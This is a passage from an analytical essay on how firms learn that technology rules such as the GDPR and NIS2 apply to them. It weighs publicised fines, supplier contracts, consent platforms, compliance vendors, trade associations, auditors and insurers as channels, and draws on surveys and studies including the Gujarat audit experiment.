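Spain is where news of fines has the best chance of teaching ordinary firms. It accounts for 1,048 of the fines in the CMS database, or 39%, and its average fine is much lower than in most other countries. CMS notes that some authorities publish fines of only a few hundred euros, while others seem to publish only large ones. Spain's authority names the companies it fines, so CMS can tell that one telecommunications provider received more than 80 of the Spanish fines. The official gazette also lists fines above €1 million on companies. Not all the Spanish fines teach firms something, because the authority also often fines private individuals, typically over security cameras. Many fines may go unnoticed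 even in Spain, since CMS added 116 Spanish fines in its latest yearly edition, while the EDPB counted 324 for 2025.

The Irish authority imposes few fines and names the companies when it announces large ones. It leads the cases against many technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. In 2025 it fined TikTok €530 million for unlawfully transferring European users' data to China, while its other three fines that year totalled about €773,000. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported that companies had so far paid only about €20 million of the €4.04 billion in fines because of legal challenges. A small Irish firm that follows the news will have heard about TikTok's large GDPR fine, but it will have found few cases about firms like itself.

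Germany imposed more fines than Spain in 2025, yet the public hears of few of these cases. Germany's average fine of €96,400 is misleading, because the federal data protection commissioner imposed two fines totalling €45 million on a single telecommunications company. If the EDPB's total includes them, the other 497 fines averaged about €6,300. Fines of that size probably went to smaller organisations, whose cases would be the most instructive for other small firms, but noyb says many German authorities do not publish their decisions. Besides the fines it lists as German, the CMS database contains 377 fines from all countries with incomplete details. Even if all 377 were German, Germany's published total for almost eight years would be at most 483, fewer than the 499 its authorities imposed in 2025 alone.

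Other countries don't fit these patterns. Slovakia imposed 542 fines in 2025, more than Germany, but they totalled €468,953, about €865 each. Fines in 2025 totalled €23,350 in Sweden, €22,000 in Norway and €13,300 in Denmark. The Swedish authority tends to give advice, reprimands and warnings before it fines anyone, and in Denmark the courts decide on fines after the authority recommends them. Luxembourg's law binds its authority to professional secrecy, so it could not publish the details of the Amazon decision, for years the second-largest fine under the GDPR. According to CMS, publishing a decision can itself count as a separate sanction in some countries. Authorities there probably cannot name firms routinely.

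Fines are also rare compared with the number of cases. noyb calculates from EDPB statistics that an average of 1.3% of cases ended in a fine between 2018 and 2023, counting both complaints and investigations that authorities opened themselves. The share ranged from 0.03% in the Netherlands to 6.84% in Slovakia. It was 0.26% in Ireland and 2.54% in Croatia, with Spain and Germany in between. In 2022 the Spanish authority received 15,128 complaints and issued 378 fines.

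These shares limit *p* in the deterrence argument. Suppose, generously, that one in 50 furniture shops that ignore the GDPR becomes the subject of a case each year. If 1.3% of those cases end in a fine, a shop's yearly chance of a fine is 0.026%, or about one in 3,800. To outweigh a compliance cost of €6,000, the fine would have to exceed €23 million, which is more than the €20 million maximum for a firm of that size. The real chance for a shop that breaks the law is somewhat higher, because the 1.3% includes cases that began with unfounded complaints. Still, an owner who knew the odds and cared only about fines would rarely have a reason to comply.

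Publicity can therefore deter small firms only if they overestimate the chance of a fine, or if they fear something else, such as the reaction of customers or staff. This gives noyb an argument for more fines as well as for publishing them. Full publication could also backfire, because a Swedish shop owner who learned that all the fines of 2025 came to €23,350 might well worry less about being fined.

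### People who already knew

Everyone who answered noyb's survey worked in data protection, so their employers already knew that the GDPR applied to them. When these respondents call fines influential, they are describing what makes a company act on duties it already knows about. Their answers cannot show whether a fine on one hairdresser would lead another to realise that the law covers appointment books, because a company unaware that the GDPR applied to it would have had no data protection staff to answer the survey.

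Johnson's study has a similar limit. Most of the employers, such as those running poultry plants or building sites, must already have known that safety law applied to them, although they may not have known every standard. The press releases changed how carefully employers followed the rules.

In an experiment by Maass and colleagues, German website owners received personal messages about their own sites. Adding a mention of fines to a message that cited the GDPR raised the share of repaired sites by only about seven percentage points, and most of the owners who acted would probably have done so without the threat.

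Defenders of the view can reply that a company may know that the GDPR applies to it and still not see that it applies to a particular activity. DLA Piper notes that the TikTok decision was the first to concern remote access to data from another country, as opposed to storage there. A company that stores its data in Frankfurt and lets engineers in Asia view it could learn from the case that the rules on transfers apply to that arrangement. In March 2025 the UK's ICO fined the software supplier Advanced about €3.5 million for security failings. This was the ICO's first fine under the UK GDPR on a company that handled data on behalf of others. Other suppliers may have assumed until then that the duties fell only on their customers, and the fine would have shown them that they were covered too.

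Those lessons mainly reach people who follow enforcement closely, who are most common in firms that already have a compliance department. The smallest firms need the lessons more but are less likely to see them. Neither Johnson nor noyb traced how news of a penalty spreads. A US survey of how many penalties firms could recall and the cookie-banner study by Dimova and colleagues come closer.

The timing of awareness in the UK is another difficulty for this view. Awareness rose among larger companies during 2017, before the GDPR applied and anyone could be fined under it. Warnings about future fines may have played a part, although most managers did not know how large the fines could be. Few of the smaller firms that had heard of the law by late 2019 can have learned of it from regular fines on similar businesses, since the ICO has fined sparingly by European standards. Many unregistered small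 firms had thus heard of the law without such fines, but had not worked out that it covered them.

A fair test of the view has to start with firms that are wrong about whether a rule covers them. Researchers could ask restaurant owners in several Spanish provinces whether the GDPR covers their security cameras, wait for the data protection authority to publicise a fine on a restaurant in one province, and then ask again in all of them. If the share of correct answers rose more in that province than elsewhere, the fine would have taught owners there that the GDPR covers their cameras. Spain is the obvious place for this test because its authority publishes so many small fines.

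## The view that suppliers, customers and advisers teach firms

Some people think most firms learn from their suppliers, customers and advisers that a technology rule applies to them. Even a small firm that never reads about fines signs contracts, uses software and hears from its accountant. A large company that knows the GDPR covers it writes data protection duties into its contracts with suppliers. The maker of a website builder adds a cookie banner and a warning for owners who switch it off. A law firm emails its clients about a new directive and offers to check whether it applies to them.

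If this view is right, somebody else often makes the hardest judgement for the firm, which is whether a rule applies to it. A restaurant owner who reads about a fine still has to work out whether the same rule covers the restaurant, but a supplier who receives a data protection contract can rely on the customer's lawyers, who have already decided that the work involves personal data. However, people usually pass rules on to protect themselves or to sell something, and this affects which firms they tell and how accurately they describe the rules.

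### From a gym chain to a print shop

Under the GDPR, an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is a controller, and one that handles the data on a controller's behalf is a processor. Article 28 requires the two to have a contract.

Suppose a chain of gyms pays a print shop with four staff to print and post its membership cards. The gym chain is the controller and the print shop is a processor, although the shop's owner thinks of it as a business that handles paper.

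A gym chain may use only data processors that offer sufficient guarantees of protection. Its data protection officer checks the list of suppliers, sees that a print shop receives 40,000 names and addresses a year, and asks the owner who can open the files and how long the shop keeps them. The owner may never have considered that the law protects an address list.

The shop then receives the contract, most of which Article 28 prescribes. The shop may use the addresses only on the gym chain's documented instructions. It must keep them confidential and secure, help the gym chain answer members who want to see or erase their data, delete or return the files when the work ends, and submit to audits by the gym chain. An owner who reads the contract learns that the GDPR exists, that it covers the card business, and what it requires there. The owner also has a reason to act, because the gym chain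 won't place the order without a signature.

The shop keeps its files with an online storage service and passes some jobs to a second printer in busy months. Under Article 28, it needs the gym chain's authorisation to use either one, and it must place the same duties on both by contract. If the second printer loses the addresses, the shop is liable to the gym chain. The owner, who first heard the term "processor" less than a month earlier, therefore has to explain it to another firm.

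This process can fail at several points. The gym chain has to know about Article 28, and an independent gym with no compliance staff may never send a contract. The print shop's owner may sign without reading. Even a careful owner can wrongly conclude that the law applies only to the work for the gym chain, because the contract covers nothing else. The shop is itself a controller for its staff records and its own customer list, but no customer has a reason to point that out. Many small firms in the DMA's survey made a similar mistake.

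Contracts can also carry duties to firms outside a law's scope. NIS2 requires covered organisations to manage security risks from their direct suppliers, so a hospital may impose security requirements on a 20-person software company that is too small for the directive to cover. The company should meet these requirements if it wants the business, but they do not mean that it must register with the authorities.

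There is little direct evidence of how often firms learn this way, apart from DSIT's interviews with a few businesses whose contracts often required them to use the legal tools for data transfers.

### What the paperwork costs and achieves

*Evidence-based GDPR Optimisation*, by the privacy group noyb, estimates that the EU has more than 100 million data processing contracts, assuming that almost all of its 30 million businesses handle personal data and that most have several processors. This is a rough estimate, but even a tenth as many contracts would reach far more firms than any authority could contact.

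In July 2025 noyb asked data protection professionals what this paperwork costs and achieves. It analysed 510 of the 1,190 responses, excluding people who skipped more than a quarter of the questions or whose companies the GDPR does not cover. Most of the 510 worked in organisations with at least 500 staff.

Checking on processors may be the most time-consuming task under the GDPR, based on adding the answers to noyb's separate questions about processors inside and outside Europe. noyb warns that adding them may be unfair, because respondents overestimated their hours so much that the totals exceeded a realistic working week. The ranking of tasks is more believable than the hours.

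Around 80% of respondents considered the contracts hardly enforceable and mere "paper compliance". Some contracts make it prohibitively expensive for the controller to use its rights, and others require every dispute to go to a US court. The European Commission has published standard contracts, but 69.9% of respondents said these had not solved the problem.

A likely reason is that the processor often writes the contract. In the survey, 85% agreed that processors often have more market power than controllers, and noyb names Amazon, Google and Microsoft as the main examples. When a café opens an account with a cloud storage company, the owner ticks a box to accept terms written by the company's lawyers. Those terms probably identify the café as the controller, which the owner needs to know, but few owners read them. Small suppliers are therefore likely to learn the most from contracts when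 a large controller hires them and they want the work. But almost every small firm buys standard online services and only some sell to large controllers, so ticking a box is probably more common.

noyb suggests replacing the contracts with duties that the law places directly on processors, and 84.7% of respondents thought this would make enforcement more likely. They may be right. However, noyb asked whether contracts protect people's data, not whether they inform the firms that receive them. Under noyb's proposal the print shop would still have its duties, but the gym chain would have less reason to write to the owner about them. A contract that no court would enforce can still be the first document in which a small firm reads that the GDPR applies to it.

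### Consent platforms on websites

Researchers can measure the spread of compliance software more easily than the effect of contracts, because some of the software is visible from outside the firm. A consent management platform (CMP) supplies a website with a cookie banner, records each visitor's choice and sends it to advertising companies. The site's owner mostly has to paste in some code.

Jha, Trevisan and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms*, followed 11,819 websites with national domains in countries where the GDPR applies, including the UK. They checked monthly snapshots in a public archive from January 2015 to December 2023 to see whether each page loaded anything from 84 known consent management platforms. About 5% of the sites used a platform just before the GDPR took effect in May 2018. The share reached 30% at the beginning of 2021 and 42%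 in late 2023.

The number of sellers also grew, from fewer than 20 platforms active on these sites before the GDPR to 35 by the end of 2019. Another 30 appeared in 2020. All these sellers had a commercial reason to tell website owners about the law.

Two of the researchers work for a platform, illow.io, but anyone can check the counts, since the archive is public and the team released its code. The choice of sites is a bigger concern, because all of them were in the archive for nine years and so are more established than the average website. Among the million most popular sites worldwide, only 13.1% used a platform in December 2023. On the other hand, the archive visits sites from the United States and can miss platforms that load only for Europeans, and the researchers could not detect banners that site owners had built themselves.

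Some owners may have responded to the GDPR without a platform. The share of sites with neither a platform nor a potential tracker rose from 20% in May 2019 to 35% in December 2023. Jha and colleagues think that some large sites built their own consent tools, while smaller ones decided that tracking was not worth the trouble. An owner who removed trackers after learning about the law may have understood it better than one who bought a banner.

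### Laws taking effect, court rulings and fines

Hils, Woods and Böhme (2020), in *Measuring the Emergence of Consent Management on the Web*, compared the growth of consent management platforms with the dates of legal events. They looked for six large platforms in 161 million automated visits, made between March 2018 and September 2020, to web pages that people had shared on Twitter and Reddit. Among the 10,000 most popular websites, the share with a platform rose from less than 1% to almost 10%, with jumps when the GDPR took effect and when California's privacy law did in January 2020.

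Hils and colleagues marked fines and new guidance on the same timeline, including the French authority's €50 million fine on Google and an €11.5 million Italian fine on the energy company EGL, and saw little change after them. This is some evidence against the view that firms learn from publicised fines, but the test was weak. There were few fines before late 2020, and the Italian one was for telemarketing and unsolicited contracts, which would not have prompted firms to adopt a cookie banner. The researchers add that more frequent or larger fines might have more effect.

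A court ruling may have had a larger effect. In May 2020 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that websites need visitors' explicit consent for non-essential cookies and that letting them opt out is not enough. About 10% of German sites used a platform in mid-2020, the lowest share among the five large countries that Jha and colleagues compared, and 35% did by the end of the year. Jha and colleagues attribute the jump to the ruling. Something similar had happened in Italy, where the data protection authority required cookie banners by June 2015. From then on about 10% of Italian sites used a platform, when hardly any sites elsewhere did, and by the end of 2017 one Italian company, Iubenda, supplied 90.3% of the Italian sites that used one.

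A new ruling or a law taking effect gives suppliers a better sales pitch than a fine on Google does. A platform's sales staff or a web designer can tell every German client that its old banner no longer meets the law, and since what date. This would explain the pattern, but news coverage also peaks when a law takes effect, and neither team asked owners who had told them about the rule.

Most owners probably first learned of the GDPR from a source other than a platform. Hils and colleagues cite a study in which 46% of sampled European websites showed a cookie notice in January 2018 and 62% did just after the GDPR took effect. Only about 5% of the sites that Jha and colleagues followed were using a platform at that point. The samples differ, but most early notices must have come from somewhere else. Owners who later switched to a platform already knew they needed a banner, but the platform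 could give them a better idea of what counts as valid consent.

Platforms also have more reason to recruit some sites than others. *The Commodification of Consent* (Woods and Böhme, 2020) describes how consent became an asset that firms trade. A visitor who clicks "accept" on one site can give permission to a coalition of websites and advertising companies, and advertising companies pay €1,200 a year to be on the industry's main list. They benefit from recruiting sites that carry advertising, but gain nothing if a plumber finds out about the GDPR, even though the contact form on the plumber's site also collects personal data.

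Adoption rates by site popularity fit this view. In May 2020, 13% of the 1,000 most popular sites used one of the six platforms, compared with 4% of the top 100 and 1.5% of the top million. Sites in the top 100 can often build their own tools.

### How sellers distort the message

People who sell help with a rule have a reason to make it sound more dangerous than it is. The classic evidence comes from US employment law. Employers could traditionally dismiss staff without giving a reason, but from the 1970s courts in many states began to allow exceptions. Under one exception, the implied-contract doctrine, an employee can sue over a dismissal without good cause if, for example, the staff handbook promised fair treatment.

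In *Professional Construction of Law*, Edelman, Abraham and Erlanger (1992) compared published wrongful-discharge cases in six states with the advice to employers in journals for personnel managers and lawyers. They found a "striking disparity", with the journals describing a much greater threat than the cases supported. The real risk was probably somewhat higher than the published cases suggested, because those cases leave out disputes that were settled privately. But the people who gave the warnings also drafted the handbooks and policies that were supposed to remove the danger.

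*New Developments in Wrongful Discharge*, an article for employers, shows how a warning can mislead without false figures. It reports a California survey in which employees won about 75% of jury trials, with an average award of around $300,000, and adds that employers spent an average of $80,000 defending a case. An employer facing a jury would therefore expect to lose about $305,000. But if only one dismissal in 1,000 reached a jury, the expected cost would be about $305 per dismissal. The warning gives the size of the penalty but not its probability. The many headlines about the GDPR's €20 million maximum fine have the same fault.

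Vendors can misdescribe a firm's duties as well as exaggerate the penalties. The law professor Ari Waldman attended industry conferences, watched product demonstrations and interviewed privacy professionals and the companies that sell them compliance software. ProMarket's *When We Outsource Privacy Compliance We May Undermine Privacy Protection*, Waldman's summary of the research, reports that a professional association listed 51 such companies in 2017 and 192 in a later edition of its list. Almost 72% of vendors at some point marketed their products as achieving general GDPR compliance, but most products covered no more than two or three of its requirements. One company with 13 staff, none of them lawyers, claimed that its technology "makes it easy to comply with any data-related legislation."

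In *Privacy Law's False Promise*, Waldman (2020) explains how products that cover only part of a law can come to be treated as compliance with all of it. The argument builds on later work by Lauren Edelman, first author of the study on dismissals, about laws against discrimination at work. Those laws are vague, so compliance staff decide what they mean in practice, and they tend to focus on avoiding lawsuits. They set up training, written policies and complaint procedures. Other companies copy these, and judges gradually accept them as evidence of compliance, even at companies that still fail to hire or promote minorities. This is known as symbolic compliance, and Waldman argues that privacy law is heading the same way.

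Waldman's interviews show how such a process works, but not how many firms it affects. Waldman also accepts that many privacy professionals work hard to protect consumers, and that outside suppliers can do things a start-up cannot do for itself. Large companies can test a product and negotiate changes before they buy, while small ones usually have to rely on what the seller tells them.

A firm that buys a product covering only part of a rule may be harder to teach than one that knows nothing about the rule. Suppose the owner of a small travel agency installs a cookie banner from a company that promises GDPR compliance. The owner knows the law covers the agency but wrongly believes there is nothing left to do, even though copies of customers' passports are still in an open folder. An owner who had never heard of the GDPR might look it up after a news story, but this one sees no reason to,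 having already paid somebody to deal with it.

### Whether an exaggerated warning still helps

Defenders of sellers can reply that a firm still learns from an exaggerated warning that a rule applies to it. An owner who gets an alarming email from a consultant may greatly overestimate the chance of a fine but correctly conclude that the GDPR covers the business. Accurate guidance on an official website doesn't help an owner who never looks for it.

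American employers' response to the implied-contract doctrine gives the reply some support. Judges developed the doctrine case by case, and no agency was in charge of announcing it, so employers must have heard about it from lawyers, personnel managers or one another. Autor, Donohue and Schwab (2006), in *The Costs of Wrongful-Discharge Laws*, estimate that the doctrine reduced employment by 0.8% to 1.7% in the states that adopted it. They found no reliable effect from two other exceptions that courts introduced.

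If the threat was as inflated as Edelman and colleagues argue, the fall in employment means that some people went without jobs because employers feared lawsuits that were unlikely to come. But the doctrine may really have been expensive, through private settlements and extra caution over dismissals, and employers may have judged it correctly. The fall doesn't show which explanation is right.

The newest evidence on consent platforms is more favourable than Waldman's account would suggest. *Markets for Consent* (Zac and Bechtold, 2026) covers 32,899 websites in 12 European countries over eight months. Sites with a platform processed less personal data and committed fewer privacy violations on average than sites without one, although platforms with aggressive tracking and ties to advertising companies were over-represented among the larger providers. Owners who buy a platform may already have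 cared more about the law, which would explain some of the difference. Still, if platforms mostly sold false reassurance, sites that use them should do no better than sites that don't.

Having a platform does not guarantee compliance, though. More than half of the sites with a platform that Jha and colleagues examined still let potential trackers set cookies before the visitor had made a choice. This figure may overstate the problem for European visitors, because the archive visited the sites from the United States. When the researchers opened 20 of the sites from Italy, none let the trackers set cookies before consent. *One String to Rule Them All* (2026) cites a finding of similar faults in the United States, where only 15% of publishers correctly recorded a visitor's opt-out in a newer industry signal.

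The reply is most convincing when the seller is right about who the rule covers and exaggerates only the penalty. Sellers also gain from telling firms that a rule covers them when it doesn't, or that they have heavy duties when they have light ones. A consultant on the EU AI Act earns nothing from a sole trader who correctly believes that using ChatGPT brings only minor obligations. Advisers can also understate a firm's duties, as they probably did with some of the small British firms that said they had been told not to bother registering with the ICO.

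Sellers also have little reason to contact firms that cannot pay. A one-person business that keeps its clients' details on a phone has no website that advertisers would want to use, no large customer to send it a contract and no budget for a consultant. It may have an accountant, but the accountant probably gets paid for the tax return whether or not they mention data protection.

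## The view that trade associations and auditors teach firms

On this view, firms learn best from people they trust who already know their business. A trade association wants its members to renew each year, so it has a reason to tell even the smallest of them about a new rule, including one-person businesses that no consultant bothers to contact. An auditor checking something else may also notice that a rule covers the firm.

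### What an association can add

The GDPR applies to "personal data", and the owner of a hair salon may not realize that the salon holds any. A hairdressers' association knows that its members keep appointment books, staff rotas and notes on customers who react badly to hair dye. It can tell them that the law covers all three, and that the allergy notes are health data, which need extra protection. It can also send them a privacy notice that is complete except for the salon's name.

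The wording of guidance can decide whether an owner recognises that a rule applies. *Data Protection Authorities and their Awareness-raising Duties under the GDPR* (Cochrane, Jasmontaite-Zaniewicz and Barnard-Wills, 2020) compares two checklists that regulators wrote for small firms. The British one first asks whether the firm has a record of the personal data it holds. The Swedish one asks whether the firm has a customer register and whether customers can book a time. A salon owner who believes the business holds no data will probably answer no to the British question and stop reading, but has to answer yes to the Swedish ones. A trade association can be even more specific, because its members all do similar work.

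### The STAR II interviews

Much of the evidence on associations comes from STAR II, a project the EU helped to fund from 2018 to 2020. The Hungarian data protection authority ran it with the company Trilateral Research and the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. *Report on the SME experience of the GDPR* (Barnard-Wills, Cochrane and colleagues, 2019) covers the law's first year, when the team interviewed representatives of 22 associations with small and medium-sized members, surveyed small firms online and spoke to 11 more firms in person.

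About two-thirds of the firms in the survey had looked for guidance outside their national authority, most often from trade associations. Chambers of commerce, EU bodies and general web searches came next. Law firms and auditors ranked lower, and national governments came last.

That ranking is weak evidence. Only 52 to 60 firms answered each question, most of them in Denmark and Hungary, and a Danish association of small firms had circulated the questionnaire. A firm that received the survey from an association is likely to name associations as a source of help. The respondents were also unusually active, since 57% had contacted their national authority, compared with one in ten of the firms the team met in person. Barnard-Wills and colleagues advise against using the survey to rank or quantify anything.

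The firms the team met were more ordinary and included a pharmacy, a childcare business and a wine producer. About half had done nothing to prepare for the GDPR. One knew of the national authority from the news but could not see what its work had to do with the business. Firms that did seek guidance mentioned getting it from lawyers, chambers of commerce and an IT consultancy.

Half of the 22 associations interviewed had produced guidance or training on the GDPR, and just under a quarter had produced a great deal, including toolkits and model contracts. These shares are probably too high for associations in general, because the team approached 96 and the more active ones were more likely to agree to an interview. If none of the other 74 offered anything, the share of all 96 with guidance or training would be 11%.

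Four associations stopped offering GDPR training, partly because demand fell and members were unwilling to pay. An association that responds to demand will teach a rule when it is in the news, around the date it takes effect. Someone who opens a salon two years later has missed the workshops, even though the law applies from the salon's first booking.

Several representatives thought their members knew that the GDPR existed but not what it required in detail. Many said that small firms were held back more by a lack of time, money and expertise than by a lack of awareness. But the representatives also reported false beliefs among small firms, including that the GDPR did not apply to them, that what they held was not "data", and that only health businesses handle sensitive information. Someone from the same trade is well placed to correct such mistakes.

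The associations believed that their members were better informed than other firms. They may be right, but several also reported a jump in membership in April and May 2018, which they attributed to the GDPR help they offered. Firms that joined for that help already knew they needed it, so part of any difference between members and non-members arose before the associations had told them anything.

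### Regulators working through associations

Cochrane and colleagues, who include two of the STAR II researchers, propose that data protection authorities use associations to reach small firms. In the interviews they draw on, none of the 18 authorities mentioned collecting small firms' contact details, and the authorities mostly seemed to follow what the article calls a "we publish it, you find it" model. Associations already have mailing lists. One British association for a single sector put a guide to the GDPR in its quarterly magazine, ran a countdown on social media and sent speakers to conferences.

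Under the proposal, an authority and an association would write guidance together. The association knows which questions its members ask and what format they will read, and the authority can give answers that carry legal weight. The authority could also train the staff who answer members' calls. A firm with a question about security cameras would then get a reliable answer from people it already calls about other matters. Some firms might avoid asking the authority because they fear that a question could lead to an investigation. One association told the STAR II team that its members preferred to ask it for that reason.

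Cochrane and colleagues accept that the plan has difficulties. Associations usually reserve their guidance for members, as part of what the fee buys, while an authority has a duty to every firm. In the UK, only about half of businesses of any size named associations as a source of help with regulation, so members-only guidance would miss a large share of firms. Associations are also less prominent in some countries, and the article gives Hungary and Lithuania as examples.

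Some authorities also avoid specific advice on principle. One told the researchers that it answered only the general question, to avoid implying that there was only one way to comply. Small firms want specific advice. An interviewee complained that official guidance suited companies with specialist staff and not "people doing paperwork late at night at the kitchen table". Some associations also hold back because they fear liability if their legal advice is wrong. Joint guidance would help, provided the authority were willing to be precise.

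The researchers did not test whether firms that received an association's guidance understood the law better. They turned to associations partly because small firms were harder to engage than they had expected. This weakens the study, because it had to rely on the associations' opinions in place of the firms' own. It also supports the proposal, because a regulator trying to reach the same firms will have the same difficulty.

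### Austria's registration campaign

Every business in Austria has to join the Austrian Economic Chamber (WKÖ). The country's law implementing NIS2, the NISG 2026, took effect on 1 October 2026, and covered firms have until 4 January 2027 to register. On 4 December, the chamber and the new Federal Office for Cybersecurity urged firms to check quickly whether the law covered them (WKÖ, 2026). The chamber estimated that about 4,000 firms were in scope and said that only about 1,300 had registered. It warned of fines of up to €50,000 for failing to register and offered an online tool for checking coverage.

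*§ 2 WKG Mitgliedschaft* (Jusline) makes membership in the Austrian Economic Chamber (WKÖ) compulsory for anyone who lawfully runs a business in crafts, industry, commerce, banking, transport, tourism or other services. WKÖ (2025) counts more than 590,000 member businesses, 93% of which have nine or fewer staff. The chamber can therefore contact almost any firm that a rule covers, which no voluntary association could do.

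But the 4,000 firms are fewer than one in 140 of the chamber's members. Nearly every member can safely ignore a general warning about the law, and members may get used to doing so. The chamber tried to prevent this by pointing out that the law covers firms in all industries, and that a side activity can be enough, such as providing managed IT services within a corporate group. If a hotel group has a subsidiary that runs the computers for all its hotels, its managers would probably not realise that a message about critical infrastructure applied to them. A tool that checks each activity in turn is more likely to identify such firms.

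The other 2,700 firms may have known about the law, since they still had a month to register. A jump in registrations in late December would not prove that the campaign worked, because deadlines cause a rush anyway.

A survey suggests that uncertainty about coverage explains at least some of the delay. Of the 1,396 Austrian firms surveyed, 24% did not know which rules applied to them and 25% thought that none of those listed did, according to KPMG's *NISG 2026* (2026). Some of the 25% were no doubt right. KPMG sells compliance services and so has an interest in such findings, but the chamber has less to gain and was worried enough to issue its own warning. KPMG's release gave the registration deadline as 31 December, four days before the chamber's date. A firm that relied on KPMG's date would only have registered early, whereas a date that was too late could have led to a fine.

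### Associations that lobby against the rules they explain

The chamber had earlier tried to keep many of these firms out of the law. In *EU-Cybersicherheitsstrategie und Vorschlag für eine NIS 2-RL* (2021), its comment on the draft directive, WKÖ called the planned scope clearly too wide. It wanted to exempt small firms completely and to cover medium-sized firms, those with fewer than 250 staff, only if special circumstances justified it. It also wanted to remove waste management, arguing that bin collections continue when the computers fail because crews have their routes on paper. NIS2 still covers waste management.

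This kind of lobbying could make an association worse at teaching its members. A waste company that had read its chamber's arguments might have concluded that the law would not, or should not, apply to it. An association that still hopes to weaken or delay a rule also has little reason to tell members to start preparing, since early preparation makes the burden look manageable.

Lobbying can also make an association a better teacher, because its staff have to study a rule's scope years before most members hear of it. In its 2021 comment, WKÖ asked for clear boundaries so that firms could tell whether the rules applied to them, and asked that businesses with mixed activities be in scope only if the listed activities alone reached the size threshold. In December 2026 it warned members that side activities could bring them into scope, so it was describing the law as passed, not the law it had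 wanted. Its tone had already softened by 2024, when it commented on an Austrian draft, welcoming the aims and blaming most of the remaining unclear points on the directive itself.

The Austrian case is only one example, and a chamber that represents every industry may be more cautious than an association whose members all stand to lose from the same rule. Having an official campaign partner also makes it harder to mislead members, since an association can less easily play down a duty in a leaflet that carries the regulator's name. This is another argument for joint guidance.

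### How an audit reveals a missed duty

A trade association describes a rule to many firms at once, and each must still compare the description with its own facts, whereas an auditor examines the facts of one firm. Suppose a company with 70 staff runs computer systems for dental clinics, and a large customer asks it for a certificate under ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security. The standard requires a company to keep track of the laws and contracts that bear on its security, so the certification auditor asks for a list of them. The list includes the GDPR but not NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive. The auditor knows how many people work there and that the directive covers providers of IT services, and therefore records a gap that the company must close.

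The company had heard of NIS2 but thought it applied only to power stations. The auditor corrected that belief incidentally, since the customer had asked only for a certificate. Certifiers generally may not advise the clients they certify, so the auditor can say that something is missing but must leave the solution to the company or a consultant.

It is unclear how often this happens. Association representatives told Barnard-Wills and colleagues that small firms with questions about the GDPR sometimes asked auditors they already worked with, but those firms knew they had a question. KPMG's figures suggest that a check for one rule offers many chances to discover another. Among the Austrian firms that said the NISG covered them, 55% also named the AI Act and 47% the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products. Someone checking such a firm's network security will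 probably come across software that one of the other laws covers.

### Banks and insurers that check their customers

Visa, Mastercard and other card companies require the banks that process card payments to check that shops follow a shared security standard, PCI DSS. A small shop usually has to complete a questionnaire every year on how it handles card details, while the largest retailers need an outside assessor.

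The payment card standard is a contract term, not a law. A shop cannot take cards without a bank or payment company to process them, so somebody always has a complete list of the shops the standard covers. A café owner therefore receives the questionnaire without having to work out whether the standard applies. The owner may still tick the boxes without understanding them. The questions also cover only card payments, so a café that passes learns nothing from them about its legal duties to the people on its mailing list.

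Cyber insurers are in a better position to teach the law itself. A firm that applies for cover against data breaches typically has to state how many customer records it holds and how it protects them, and the owner may be counting them for the first time. Unlike consultants, insurers pay when an insured firm loses data, which gives them a reason to describe the risk correctly. The law professor Shauhin Talesh argued in a 2018 article that insurers had come to act as compliance managers for the businesses they insure, because they sell advice on privacy law and security along with the cover.

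Talesh's later study, *Insuring Cyberinsecurity* (2025), is less encouraging. It draws on interviews, observation and industry documents to argue that cyber insurers have in effect become regulators but have not managed to reduce breaches. Their services reassure customers and the public but do little to secure data, and Talesh calls them largely symbolic. Insurers also influence what firms take privacy law to mean, which resembles what Waldman found among sellers of privacy software.

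This evidence is about whether insured firms became safer. A firm can still learn from an insurer that it must report data breaches, even if its network stays as weak as before. However, few owners apply for cyber insurance before they begin to see their data as a risk.

### Auditors and the firms that pay them

An auditor who finds an unwelcome duty may lose the client. The best evidence of this problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where a 1996 court order requires plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures emissions, and reports to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether a different arrangement would produce more honest audits.

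Plants and auditors both said that a report under the existing audit system could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $200 to $300), less than the cost of taking the readings. When independent technical agencies measured the same pollutants at the same places, they found that 29% of the audits had falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

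The experiment covered all 473 plants that had to submit these audits in two industrial regions. Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned half of them to a new system that lasted two years. They chose the auditor for each plant, paid every auditor a flat fee from a central fund, and sent the technical agencies to repeat a random 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year they also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy.

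Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant was within the limit. The same auditors reported more accurately under the new system than under the old one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people. The plants then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. The researchers introduced all the changes together, so the experiment did not measure how much each one contributed.

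The old system misled firms that might have learned from an audit. A plant that bought a report without measurements got advice on pollution control from someone who did not know what the plant emitted, along with an unfounded assurance that nothing was wrong. An auditor who wants to keep a client has the same motive to overlook a law that would cost the client money, and few clients complain about such an omission.

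Auditors can also overstate a firm's legal duties. The Gujarat auditors earned nothing extra for reporting bad news, but an accounting group that sells both audits and compliance advice may gain from telling a client it has a new duty. Whether the group understates or overstates the client's duties will depend on which service brings in more money.

Duflo and colleagues presume that the plants in Gujarat cleaned up because the regulator would now receive accurate reports, and the regulator already punished serious violations often when it had evidence. The audits probably did not work by teaching the plants the rules, though some managers may have learned from accurate readings how much their plants emitted. The experiment does not separate fear of penalties from this learning, but fear better explains why the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made larger cuts.

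### Audits that only reach firms that already know

An auditor can tell a firm that a rule covers it only if the auditor is already there for another reason. If the rule itself requires the audit, a firm that has missed the rule won't hire an auditor to comply with it. This applies to the bias audits that New York City requires for hiring algorithms, and in principle to the yearly audits that Illinois will require of the largest AI developers from 2028.

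Gujarat's audit rule had the same weakness. Whether a plant needed an audit depended on what it made, where its waste water went and how much there was. For makers of certain dyes, the requirement began at about 25,000 litres a day. A growing dye works could pass that volume without noticing, and no auditor would measure it until somebody noticed. The experiment included only plants already classed as needing an audit, so its findings on how to make audits honest don't explain how a plant learns that it needs one.

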